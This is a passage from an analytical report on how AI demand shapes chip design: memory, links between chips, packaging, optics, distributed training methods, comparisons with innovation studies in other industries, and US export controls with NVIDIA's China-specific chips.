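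These forecasts have changed quickly. In February, IDC (2026) expected phone sales to grow 1.9% in 2027, and it now expects them to fall 12.6%. But the harm to other buyers is already clear, and its cause is different from the one in the case of 64-bit arithmetic. Scientists lost speed because NVIDIA redesigned the chip they were using, whereas phone buyers are losing out because AI companies can pay more for the same factories. That would happen even if nobody invented anything.

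### A lasting incentive or a price spike

A high price encourages long research projects only if companies expect it to last until the new technology is ready. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, while Micron, one of the three makers of HBM, says the shortage will worsen through 2028 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). A new memory design begun today could easily reach the market after the shortage ends. The price spike is therefore a good reason to build factories and write memory-saving software, but a weaker one to start developing a new kind of memory.

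The shortage can even weaken the case for some of the new designs. FengHuang, for example, would keep most of a model in LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because it is cheaper per gigabyte than HBM. Flash stacks rely on a similar saving. But the shortage has also raised the prices of ordinary DRAM and flash, which could shrink both savings.

The longer trend is better evidence of a price effect. HBM was already becoming more expensive relative to ordinary memory before the shortage began in late 2025, and Ma and Patterson expect the price gap to keep widening after the shortage ends. SanDisk also proposed high-bandwidth flash before the worst of the price rises. But researchers conceived processing in memory several decades ago, and HBM dates from 2013, so AI demand cannot have inspired either, though it may be why they are worth developing now.

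Engineers could also be responding to the unused arithmetic capacity, as Rosenberg would have argued. A chip that uses only a tenth of its arithmetic capacity is an obvious thing to improve, whatever memory costs. One test will be whether companies keep working on the new designs after the shortage ends and ordinary memory is cheap again.

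## Links between chips

Many models are too large for one chip's memory. Amazon's Ergo takes up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, nearly twice the 288 gigabytes on a Rubin GPU. Training also needs many chips because it takes roughly six calculations per parameter for every token. Training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens would take one Rubin about 125 years, even if the chip sustained 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. Developers therefore divide the work among chips, which have to exchange data.

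### Four ways to divide the work

Large systems usually combine several of these methods.

| Split | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| By data (data parallelism) | A copy of the whole model | Gradients, once per training step |
| By layer (pipeline parallelism) | Several consecutive layers | Each token's values, where one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin |
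| Within a layer (tensor parallelism) | A slice of every layer | Partial results, usually twice per layer |
| By expert (expert parallelism) | Some of the experts in each layer | Each token's values, to its chosen experts and back |

The amount of data sent between chips varies widely. For Llama 3 70B at 16-bit precision, the gradients for one training step take up 140 gigabytes. The values for one token take up only 16 kilobytes, but splitting each layer across chips requires 160 exchanges of that size per token, two for each of the model's 80 layers.

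### Fast links and slow links

Chip designers connect chips into groups with fast links and join the groups through a slower network. Engineers call the fast links the scale-up network and the slower one the scale-out network. A Rubin GPU has nearly seven times as much bandwidth to the other 71 GPUs in its rack as to the rest of the data center. When developers split a model within a layer or by expert, they usually keep the split inside one group, because those chips exchange data many times per token. A split by data can span several groups.

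Bandwidth is only part of what makes a link fast. The time to send a message is roughly

time = delay + size / bandwidth

Rubin's 3 terabytes a second counts both directions, so each GPU can send 1.5 terabytes a second. Sending 140 gigabytes of gradients at that rate takes 93 milliseconds, so a delay of a few microseconds barely matters. Sending one token's 16 kilobytes takes about 0.01 microseconds, so the same delay makes up nearly all of the total time.

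### Growth in links and in group size

The next table gives the bandwidth of NVLink, NVIDIA's scale-up network. The V100 and A100 link figures come from the reseller Hardware Nation, which reproduces NVIDIA's tables. The later figures come directly from NVIDIA, including its current Rubin specification.

| GPU | Link bandwidth per GPU (gigabytes per second) | GPUs per group | 16-bit arithmetic per GPU (trillion calculations per second) |
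|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 8 | 125 |
| A100 (2020) | 600 | 8 | 312 |
| H100 (2022) | 900 | 8 | 989 |
| B200 (2024) | 1,800 | 72 | 2,250 |
| Rubin (2026) | 3,000 | 72 | 4,000 |

Link bandwidth per GPU grew tenfold from the V100 to Rubin, while 16-bit arithmetic grew 32-fold. Since the H100, links have improved 3.3-fold, arithmetic 4-fold and memory bandwidth 5.7-fold. If links and arithmetic are complements, this lag should make better links more valuable. But a finished chip's specifications also reflect how hard each part was to improve. NVIDIA first announced 3,600 gigabytes a second for Rubin's links and later lowered the figure to 3,000. It also lowered the figure for the chip's memory bandwidth.

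The size of the group changed much more abruptly, from 8 GPUs to 72 in one generation. NVIDIA connects this to mixture-of-experts models, which may send a token to an expert on any chip. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in most layers, or 32 per GPU in a group of 8 and fewer than 4 per GPU in a group of 72. Each GPU in the larger group therefore reads fewer weights at every step, which also eases the memory bottleneck.

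It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the links. NVIDIA reports a 50-fold improvement in mixture-of-experts inference per watt from the H100's generation to the B200's, but that figure includes the effects of faster chips and new software. In a narrower comparison, NVIDIA reports that NVLink delivers up to 2.3 times the decode output of off-the-shelf Ethernet, though one of the three models in that comparison was a simulation.

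Google connects its chips in larger groups than NVIDIA does, but less directly. Gupta and Mugazambi report that a TPU 8t pod joins 9,600 chips in a grid, and that a second network, Virgo, can connect more than 134,000. Data often has to pass through several chips to cross Google's grid, while NVIDIA's switches let any of the 72 GPUs in a rack reach any other with the same delay. The 9,600 and the 72 are therefore not directly comparable.

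### Why delay matters in inference

Ma and Patterson trace today's emphasis on bandwidth to the history of data centers. Before language models, inference usually ran on one chip. Only training needed a supercomputer, and training sends large messages. Language models need many chips for inference too, but decode works on a small batch of tokens at a time, so its messages are small and frequent.

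A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose several Rubin GPUs split every layer of Llama 3 70B to answer one user, and each of the 160 exchanges has a delay of 5 microseconds. The time per token is then about

time = 140 / (19,200 × chips) + 160 × 0.000005

in seconds, where the first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the delay.

| GPUs | Reading weights (ms) | Delay (ms) | Tokens per second |
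|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 584 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1,094 |
| 64, with half the delay | 0.11 | 0.40 | 1,945 |

Using eight times as many GPUs less than doubles the speed. With that many GPUs, halving the delay adds almost 80% to the speed, while doubling the link bandwidth would add almost nothing.

The argument weakens with larger batches. In this example, sending the data for about 460 simultaneous users would take as long as the delay. With more users, bandwidth would matter more. NVIDIA stresses both bandwidth and delay, because operators who want the most output per dollar use large batches. Ma and Patterson's case is strongest for customers who want fast answers, who might also pay for SRAM-based decode chips.

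One way to cut delay is to reduce the number of hops between chips. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips whose edges wrap around, the farthest chip is halfway along each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. For the TPU 8i, Google instead puts four chips on a board, fully connects eight boards into a group, and links the groups directly. The longest route is then seven hops, and Gupta and Mugazambi say this improves delay by up to 50% for communication-heavy work. Ma and Patterson warn that such layouts may reduce bandwidth. Google kept the grid for its training chip, which suggests that the two uses need different networks.

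Another way is to do arithmetic inside the network. When 72 chips need the sum of their partial results, the simplest method passes data around a ring in 142 steps. If a switch adds them instead, each chip sends its numbers once and gets the total back. The switches in a Rubin rack can do 130 trillion 8-bit calculations a second for this purpose, twice as many as in the previous generation.

ServeTheHome reports that the TPU 8i has an engine that does its adding on a die beside the network hardware, which avoids trips to HBM. To build this engine, Google gave up four units that earlier TPUs used to look up entries in large tables. The training chip still has such units. This trade-off suggests a change of direction rather than general improvement.

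Ma and Patterson also suggest writing small incoming messages to on-chip SRAM instead of HBM, and placing arithmetic units closer to the network connection. If a message is late, a chip could reuse an earlier result, as long as the answers stay good enough. Both authors work at Google, and the TPU 8i must have been almost finished when their article appeared. The chip's resemblance to their proposals therefore shows that Google was willing to spend money on the idea, but it isn't independent support for them.

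### Advanced packaging

The shortest links are between dies in the same package. Combining dies this way gets around the size limit on a single die, and the package's fine wiring connects processors to HBM at speeds that a circuit board cannot reach.

The main method for packaging AI chips is TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It launched in 2011, according to *谁在抢CoWoS？* from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The first version used a single sheet of silicon as the interposer, the base under the dies. The most common version today puts small silicon bridges only where dies need to connect, which makes larger packages cheaper and less likely to warp.

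CoWoS is now a mature product that TSMC cannot make fast enough. Morgan Stanley forecasts that major customers will need 1.38 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻, with NVIDIA's share falling from 56% to 45%. HBM became a tighter limit than packaging during 2025, but packaging is still scarce. *先进封装接棒摩尔定律* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, forecasts that most of TSMC's new capacity will arrive in 2027 and 2028 and that a shortage of testing equipment will last about a year longer.

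Packages will probably keep growing. TSMC says CoWoS can eventually hold 58 large dies (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*). Another step is hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly instead of through tiny solder bumps. 虎嗅网 reports that this allows about ten times as many connections in the same area.

AI customers pay for much of this work through their orders, but they did not start it. Ho (2026) interviews a former TSMC executive in *Behind CoWoS (part 2)* about how the company turned a niche laboratory concept into an industry standard. In 2011, AI companies had little money to spend on chips, so their demand explains the scale of CoWoS and its later versions much better than the original invention.

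### Optical links

Copper wires work well over short distances, but the signal fades over longer ones, and it fades sooner at higher speeds. A 72-GPU rack already contains about 5,000 copper cables. Light in glass fibre travels much farther with little loss, so data centers use it between racks. A plug-in module at the edge of a switch usually turns the electrical signals into light. Sending those signals across the circuit board to the module uses a lot of power at high speeds. Co-packaged optics shortens that path by moving the conversion next to the switch chip.

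This technology has just reached large-scale use between racks. NVIDIA announced volume production of co-packaged switches in August 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *輝達宣布共同封裝光學元件進入量產階段* (2026). In November the cloud company Lambda announced that it had used them to connect more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec. Rojas's *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (2026) reports that the companies call this the first large deployment running production AI work.

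Co-packaged optics inside a group of GPUs is at an earlier stage. NVIDIA plans groups of up to 1,152 GPUs, 16 times as many as today. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) reports that link bandwidth per rack should rise from about 130 terabytes a second in the B200's generation to more than 1,000 in Feynman, a later generation. The startup Lightmatter showed optics built into an accelerator tray at a 2026 industry summit, according to Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026). Google already uses optical switches to redirect light between chips inside its TPU pods, but the conversion between electrical signals and light happens outside the chip's package.

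AI money is more visible here than in packaging. In March 2026, partly to secure supply, NVIDIA invested $2 billion each in the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent and signed purchase agreements that give it priority on their future output. 台灣產經新聞網 cites an estimate that demand for optical modules exceeds supply by 30%, and co-packaged optics still needs lasers made from indium phosphide, which is scarce. Coherent says larger wafers would yield four times as many devices per wafer, but Lumentum's new factory will not reach volume production until mid-2028. NVIDIA's investment will therefore pay for factories as well as research, and the telecommunications industry had paid for much of the basic laser technology long before.

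### Training with less communication

Algorithms can also reduce the need for links. In ordinary data-parallel training, all the copies of the model exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train alone for H steps and then send only the overall change in its weights:

update = average over sites of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

A second optimiser applies this average to the shared model. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the average traffic 100-fold. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, sends the model in pieces to avoid large peaks in traffic, shortens each value to 4 bits, and lets training continue while the data is being sent.

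With either method, sites still have to wait for the slowest site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's latest version, which removes that wait. A central program combines the updates that have arrived and lets a delayed group catch up later. This matters because failures become constant in large systems. If each chip fails once a year, a system of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. The table shows the share of computing time spent on useful work in Google's simulations.

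| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that stops at each failure | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group that continues with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 16 independent groups | 99% | 96% | 86% |

Google trained real models and found their quality comparable to that of models trained the ordinary way. But it used only thousands of chips and simulated the failures of a larger system.

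Other developers have trained models over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run that anyone could join, with a system that checked contributions and rewarded participants for them. The run produced a 72-billion-parameter model with results broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. *Agora* (2026) also splits the model by layer, so no participant needs to hold all of it. Compression cuts the data passing between layers about 100-fold. In 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens.

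The Agora run was impressive for one over home internet connections, but small by industry standards. By the six-calculations rule, it took about 2.6 × 10²² calculations. One Rubin rack at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could do that in under three days. The contributors supplied up to 13,200 machine-days, while the rack would need about 190 GPU-days.

Between large data centers, bandwidth is less of an obstacle. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that a small task needed only 5 bits per value. At that precision, one wavelength of light carries 158 billion values a second, compared with 52 billion at 16 bits. Sending an update for a trillion-parameter model would take about six seconds, which is negligible if the sites train for many minutes between exchanges. But the 5-bit figure comes from a network with 22,000 parameters,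 and the language-model tests covered only early training, where even 1 bit was enough.

These methods mostly replace the network between groups. Each of Google's independent groups is still a tightly connected cluster, so easier long-distance training does little to reduce the value of links inside a rack. The methods help even less with fast inference. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, so if two sites that far apart split every layer of Llama 3 70B, the 160 exchanges would add 0.8 seconds to each token.

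## How strong the evidence is that demand causes the change

AI spending and chip design changed over the same years, and either could have caused the other. Spending may have led designers to change their chips, but faster low-precision arithmetic also made larger neural networks practical, and those networks proved useful enough to attract the spending. Both changes could also have a common cause. Once smaller transistors stopped making every program much faster, designers had to specialise, and neural networks were among the programs that gained most.

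To tell these apart, researchers need an event that changes demand without changing the technology. The closest example for AI chips is the export controls that cut off some Chinese companies. Other industries have had events that separate demand from technology more clearly.

### Drugs, energy and cars

A better drug sells more, so a large market can be a result of innovation as well as a cause. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population. They worked out which age groups used each type of drug, held those patterns fixed, and calculated how changes in each age group's size and income would have affected the size of each market. As the baby boomers got older, the market for young people's drugs shrank and the market for middle-aged people's drugs grew, a shift that no laboratory discovery could have caused.

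When a potential market grew by 1%, about 4% more new non-generic drugs entered it. But actual sales also seem to have grown by about 4%, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to sales. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responded to market changes 10 to 20 years in advance.

A later study found a much weaker response. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, estimate that a 1% larger expected market brings 0.23% more innovation, or one new drug for every $2.5 billion of extra revenue.

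Energy research is a better test of the price effect. American solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975, after the first oil crisis (Popp 2003, *Lessons From Patents*). Across 11 energy technologies, a 1% rise in energy prices led to about 0.35% more patents in the long run, and over half of that effect came in the first five years. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found almost the same response in 18 OECD countries.

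Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Later inventors were less likely to cite the newer energy patents, which suggests those patents gave them less to build on. Research on shorter number formats could slow in the same way while AI demand is still growing.

Energy prices affect the whole economy, so national figures like Popp's may also reflect other causes. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) avoided much of this problem by comparing car companies. Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because of tax, and each company sells in a different mix of countries. The study estimated that mix from where each company patented between 1965 and 1985, then used it to calculate the fuel price each company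 faced from 1986 to 2005.

Companies facing a 10% higher fuel price filed about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. They also tended to keep working on the technology they already knew. A company with 10% more past combustion patents filed 5.6% more new ones, but only 1.4% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles.

| Study | What rises by 1% | Change in innovation |
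|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Actual sales of a type of drug | About +1% |
| Dubois and colleagues | Expected market for a drug | +0.23% |
| Popp | Energy prices | +0.35% |
| Ley and colleagues | Average energy prices over five years | +0.34% |
| Aghion and colleagues | Fuel price facing a car company | +0.97% clean, −0.57% combustion |

These results make it likely that chip companies respond to demand too. The drug studies resemble the choice between designing chips for AI and for games, where the size of each market matters. Energy resembles memory because both are expensive inputs that companies try to use less of. Cars are closest to number formats, because 4-bit and 64-bit units compete for the same silicon much as electric and combustion cars compete for the same buyers.

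But the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to how strongly demand affects chip innovation. Once Aghion and colleagues allow for differences between countries and years, the fuel prices in their study typically vary by only about 11%. NVIDIA's annual sales grew 3.5-fold in two years, and an elasticity measured on small changes may not hold for such a large one. The car study also covers 3,412 patent holders, whereas a handful of companies design most AI chips, so one decision at NVIDIA can change the total. Companies also had much less warning of the AI boom than they have of an ageing population. If chip research followed Popp's timing, only about half of the response to a jump in demand in early 2023 would occur by the end of 2026.

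### NVIDIA's research budget

NVIDIA's research spending has risen quickly since the boom began, growing 36.9% a year over the four years to January 2026, according to opencapital.sh's *Operating Expenses*. That rate implies a budget of about $5.3 billion at the start of those four years. The later figures come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*.

| Year ending in January | Revenue ($ billion) | Research and development ($ billion) | Research as a share of revenue |
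|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 14.2% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 9.9% |
| 2026 | 215.9 | 18.5 | 8.6% |

From 2024 to 2026, each 1% increase in revenue came with an increase of about 0.6% in research spending. That is within the range found in studies of other industries, but it is only a correlation, and successful research also raises sales. Research spending has continued to grow more slowly than revenue. NVIDIA reported that in the quarter to July 2026, revenue was up 106% from a year earlier, while operating expenses, which include research, were up 54%.

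The falling share is not strong evidence against the theory, because skilled chip engineers are scarce and a company cannot hire and train them as fast as its sales grow. But it means that research has increased far less than revenue. Some of the extra budget probably also went to higher pay.

A bigger problem is that NVIDIA's total research spending doesn't show the direction of the research, because the income statement reports it all, including software, on one line. Some of the money pays for computing. According to the *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, NVIDIA had $27 billion of multi-year cloud agreements in January 2026 to support its research. The total also leaves out research by TSMC on manufacturing, by memory makers on HBM, and by Google and Amazon on their own chips.

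NVIDIA's sales are easier to divide between networking and computing. In the quarter to April 2026, it earned $14.8 billion from data center networking, up 199% from a year earlier, and $60.4 billion from data center computing, up 77%. Networking's share of the combined total rose from about 13% to 20%. By the spending rule, that made it more worthwhile to invent better links, but we can't tell from these figures whether NVIDIA moved engineers to work on them.

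NVIDIA also describes Blackwell Ultra, the platform that uses the B300, as "optimized for agentic, reasoning, and physical AI". This directly states the company's aim, and the chip's tiny 64-bit capacity is consistent with it. But the statement is also marketing, and a company can describe almost any chip as optimised for the uses most in demand.

### Why patent counts don't settle it

Patents describe what an invention does, so they could in principle show which fields companies moved into. But the recent counts for chips come from firms that sell patent services, so they are better treated as leads than as evidence. The growth rates in one of them, an Anaqua report covered by Bernama, imply that the AI-related share of chip patents rose by only a fifth in five years (for example, from 10% to 12%). That shift is small compared with the change in who buys chips.

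The law firm Mathys & Squire counted 80,892 chip patent applications in the year to March 2024, up 22% from the year before. Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor patent applications up 22% globally to 81,000 a year* reports that the firm attributes the rise partly to AI. But filings in China account for 95% of the increase, and the firm links those to American export controls. The increase may therefore reflect trade policy more than AI demand.

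Chip companies also file patents for reasons that have little to do with how much they invent. Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The patent paradox revisited*, studied 95 American chip companies from 1979 to 1995. In surveys, the industry's research managers rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention. They relied more on secrecy, being first to market, and skill in design and manufacturing. Yet patents per million dollars of research spending doubled between 1982 and 1992, from about 0.3 to 0.6.

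Hall and Ziedonis trace most of this to an American appeals court, created in 1982, that strengthened patent holders' rights. Companies with expensive factories could suffer badly if someone else's patent stopped production, so they built up large stocks of patents to trade with one another. If patents per research dollar rose at that rate today, the number of patents would grow 41% in five years with no extra research, which is more than half of the 78% growth in Anaqua's count.

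Patents are a better measure of innovation in the car industry. Aghion and colleagues cite a survey that ranks the industry among the top three for how well patents protect against imitation. They also count only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which removes many of the less valuable ones.

Researchers could reduce the problem for chips by measuring each field's share of a company's own patents, since a race to build up patents should raise the count in every field. Popp did something similar by using energy's share of all American patents. Secrecy would still distort the result, because patents would probably miss more of the memory research than of the precision research. A company has to publish a number format so that programmers can use it, but it can more easily hide how it bonds a stack of memory dies.

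### Other explanations

Physical limits explain the timing of specialisation better than AI demand does. The cost per transistor levelled off when AI companies still had little to spend. Limits on the size of a single die explain why NVIDIA began putting two dies in each package. But these limits apply whatever a chip is for, so they cannot explain why designers favoured AI over other uses. The limits were much the same for the B300 as for the B200, yet NVIDIA cut nearly all of the B300's 64-bit arithmetic.

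Shortages can also shape chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a disruption to one input can halt chip production even when every other component is available. A shortage would explain why NVIDIA lowered Rubin's planned memory and link bandwidth while demand for both was rising, though the company may have had other reasons. Shortages also help explain why so much AI money is spent on more of what already exists. In January 2026 NVIDIA had $95.2 billion of supply-related commitments, five times its research spending for the year. However, AI demand caused much of the shortage, so demand and shortages overlap as explanations.

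HBM, CoWoS packaging and GPUs all existed before AI companies had much money to spend, so AI demand cannot explain their origins. Popp (1999) similarly suspected, in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, that some of the first new energy supply patents after the oil crises were older ideas that companies took "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. Older ideas explain later developments less well, such as 4-bit floating point in 2024, the doubling of HBM's data pins and the increase from 8 to 72 GPUs in a group.

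Some buyers design their own chips, which weakens the narrower claim that market prices steer chip innovation. Google based its first TPU on an estimate of its own needs, when hardly anyone sold AI chips. In *The magnitude of innovation by demand in a sectoral system*, Adams, Fontana and Malerba (2013) found that in the 1980s and 1990s, companies that mainly use chips held many chip patents compared with the companies that make them. Users know what their products need, and that knowledge is hard to pass on to a supplier.

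In-house design explains some details better than prices do, such as the match between the TPU 8i's on-chip memory and the caches of reasoning models, but in-house design is still a way for AI use to change chips. Buyers have also had this much influence before. Adams and colleagues describe how military, aerospace and computer customers set the speed and direction of early chip development.

### Precision, memory and links compared

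The case for demand is strongest for precision, because no rival explanation accounts for why chipmakers gave up 64-bit arithmetic that other customers wanted. Rubin's partial return to 64-bit arithmetic doesn't weaken the case much, because scientific buyers also create demand. AI demand very likely caused most of the shift to lower precision, although the end of easy scaling made the shift more attractive.

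AI demand has very probably changed how much memory designers put on a chip, as with the TPU 8i. The evidence that it has redirected research on memory technology itself is weaker, because HBM came before that demand and companies can profit from the recent shortage by building factories as well as by inventing new technology. AI money has probably sped up work on newer designs such as stacked flash, but it is unclear by how much.

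The evidence is of intermediate strength for the links between chips. The networks that connect chips in AI systems closely fit AI workloads, and Google gave up other circuitry on the TPU 8i to speed up communication. This is fairly good evidence that AI demand shaped how designers connect chips. For advanced packaging and optical communication, AI demand mostly explains the scale of production and the latest versions.

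A study modelled on the one about cars could do much to settle the question. It would measure the share of each chip company's sales that went to data centers before the boom, then track how each company divided its engineers' time between number formats, memory, links and other work as AI spending rose. Physical limits should affect companies whether or not they sell to data centers, but if demand is the cause, the companies that depended most on data centers should have changed direction most.

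Those companies may also have been better at AI chips to begin with, so the study would need a sudden change in demand that hit some harder than others, such as the loss of Chinese customers. It would also need internal records of what engineers worked on, which chip companies rarely make public.

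## What export controls show about redirected innovation

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. An important input suddenly became scarce for Chinese companies, and NVIDIA lost customers, although the technology itself had not changed. The controls are therefore a useful test of whether scarcity and lost sales redirect research. The test is imperfect because officials picked the chips that mattered most for AI and wrote each new rule partly in response to how companies had adapted to the last one.

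### What the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and has often changed what they measure.

| Date | What BIS measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic and links to other chips | Both 4,800 TPP and 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic, and arithmetic per square millimetre | 4,800 TPP, or less on a dense chip |
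| December 2024 | Bandwidth of separately sold HBM | 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic and memory bandwidth | 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second |
| November 2026 | Arithmetic that a data center provides to Chinese companies | 12 million TPP |

TPP stands for total processing performance, which multiplies speed by bit length:

TPP = trillions of calculations per second × bits per number

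BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) uses the number format that gives a chip its highest total processing performance (TPP) and excludes speed-ups from skipping zeros. TPP is the number of calculations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit calculations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Halving the bits often doubles the speed, which leaves TPP unchanged, so designers gain little by switching formats. Rubin, for example, has a TPP of 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits. But a company whose models work as well at 4 bits as at 8 gets twice as many useful calculations from the same TPP.

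The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both limits. NVIDIA's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so BIS evidently chose the limits to cover it. The rule excluded traffic between the processor and its working memory from the link figure.

A year later, BIS dropped the link limit and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and connect them. The strictest controls now covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Slightly weaker controls covered a second group, with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, according to Export Compliance Daily.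 BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI".

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the controls to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, because BIS expected them to set up servers abroad. BIS mentioned memory mainly as a warning sign, telling chip factories to be suspicious of certain orders for chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors.

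In December 2024, BIS began to control every kind of HBM then in production, but only when sold separately. NVIDIA could still ship HBM to China inside a permitted chip, but Huawei could no longer buy it for its own chips.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the controls by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below both limits in the table. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. A company's shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half its shipments of that chip to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

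These rules still let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that sales to Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever the buyer is, but a Chinese company could still use a data center someone else owned. BIS (2026) issued the November rule to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers count as one, and that those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

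Twelve million TPP is about 758 H200s or 85 Rubins (slightly more than one rack of Rubins). The two groups have the same arithmetic throughput by this measure, but the H200s have roughly twice the memory bandwidth in total. A Chinese company that rents older chips could therefore do much more decoding within the same limit.

### How NVIDIA redesigned its chips for China

NVIDIA made special versions of its chips to fit the first two rules. The table uses NVIDIA's specifications.

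| Chip | Market | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | General | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | China, under the 2022 rule | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | General | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | China, under the 2022 rule | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | China, under the 2023 rule | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

The A800 and H800 kept their full speed for AI arithmetic and lost only link bandwidth, but the 2023 rule blocked both. For the H20, NVIDIA instead cut arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's, just below the rule's performance limit of 2,400, while keeping the H100's full link bandwidth and adding faster memory. The H20's processor is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, which is also below the limit of 3.2 for weaker chips.

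The H20 is poor for training but good for decoding. With 8-bit weights, Llama 3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 20.9. For a single user, that allows at most 57 tokens a second on the H20 and 48 on the H100. Training depends mostly on arithmetic, so the H20 is nearly seven times slower at it. The H20 also gains less from batching, because arithmetic becomes the limit at around 37 users, compared with about 300 on the H100.

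The 2023 rule therefore left China with a good inference chip shortly before reasoning models made decoding much more important. Chinese customers bought $4.6 billion of H20s in NVIDIA's quarter to April 2025, though they had few better legal options. That month, the US government began to require a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. It started granting licences in August.

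These redesigns suggest that no single feature decides how useful an AI chip is. Chinese companies still trained good models on chips with slower links. A limit on arithmetic made training much harder but hardly affected decoding for small numbers of users. The roofline rule predicts this pattern, because cutting a feature matters only for work that depends on it. A control that measures one feature therefore becomes weaker when companies start using chips for work that doesn't depend on that feature.

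NVIDIA made the special versions by limiting parts of chips it had already designed, so they needed little new research. They are good evidence of how a seller adapts its products to a rule, but weak evidence that the rule changes what the seller invents. Chinese companies had much more reason to invent something new.

### Two studies of Chinese innovation

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether controls encourage innovation, using a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. A draft of the rule covered 77 types of product, but after public comments officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 before the rule with those that had imported only the dropped products, and follows both groups until 2013.

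| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patents | +30.4% |

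Importers could not fully replace American goods with goods from elsewhere, and they did more research in many fields, not just on substitutes for those goods. The percentages are approximate. Total patents rose by a slightly smaller percentage than either of the two kinds that make up the total. This could not happen with simple counts, and it probably comes from the method for handling companies with no patents.

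Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those products rose 361%, while their other applications did not rise significantly. The starting level was very low, so the increase was only about 0.07 applications per supplier per year.

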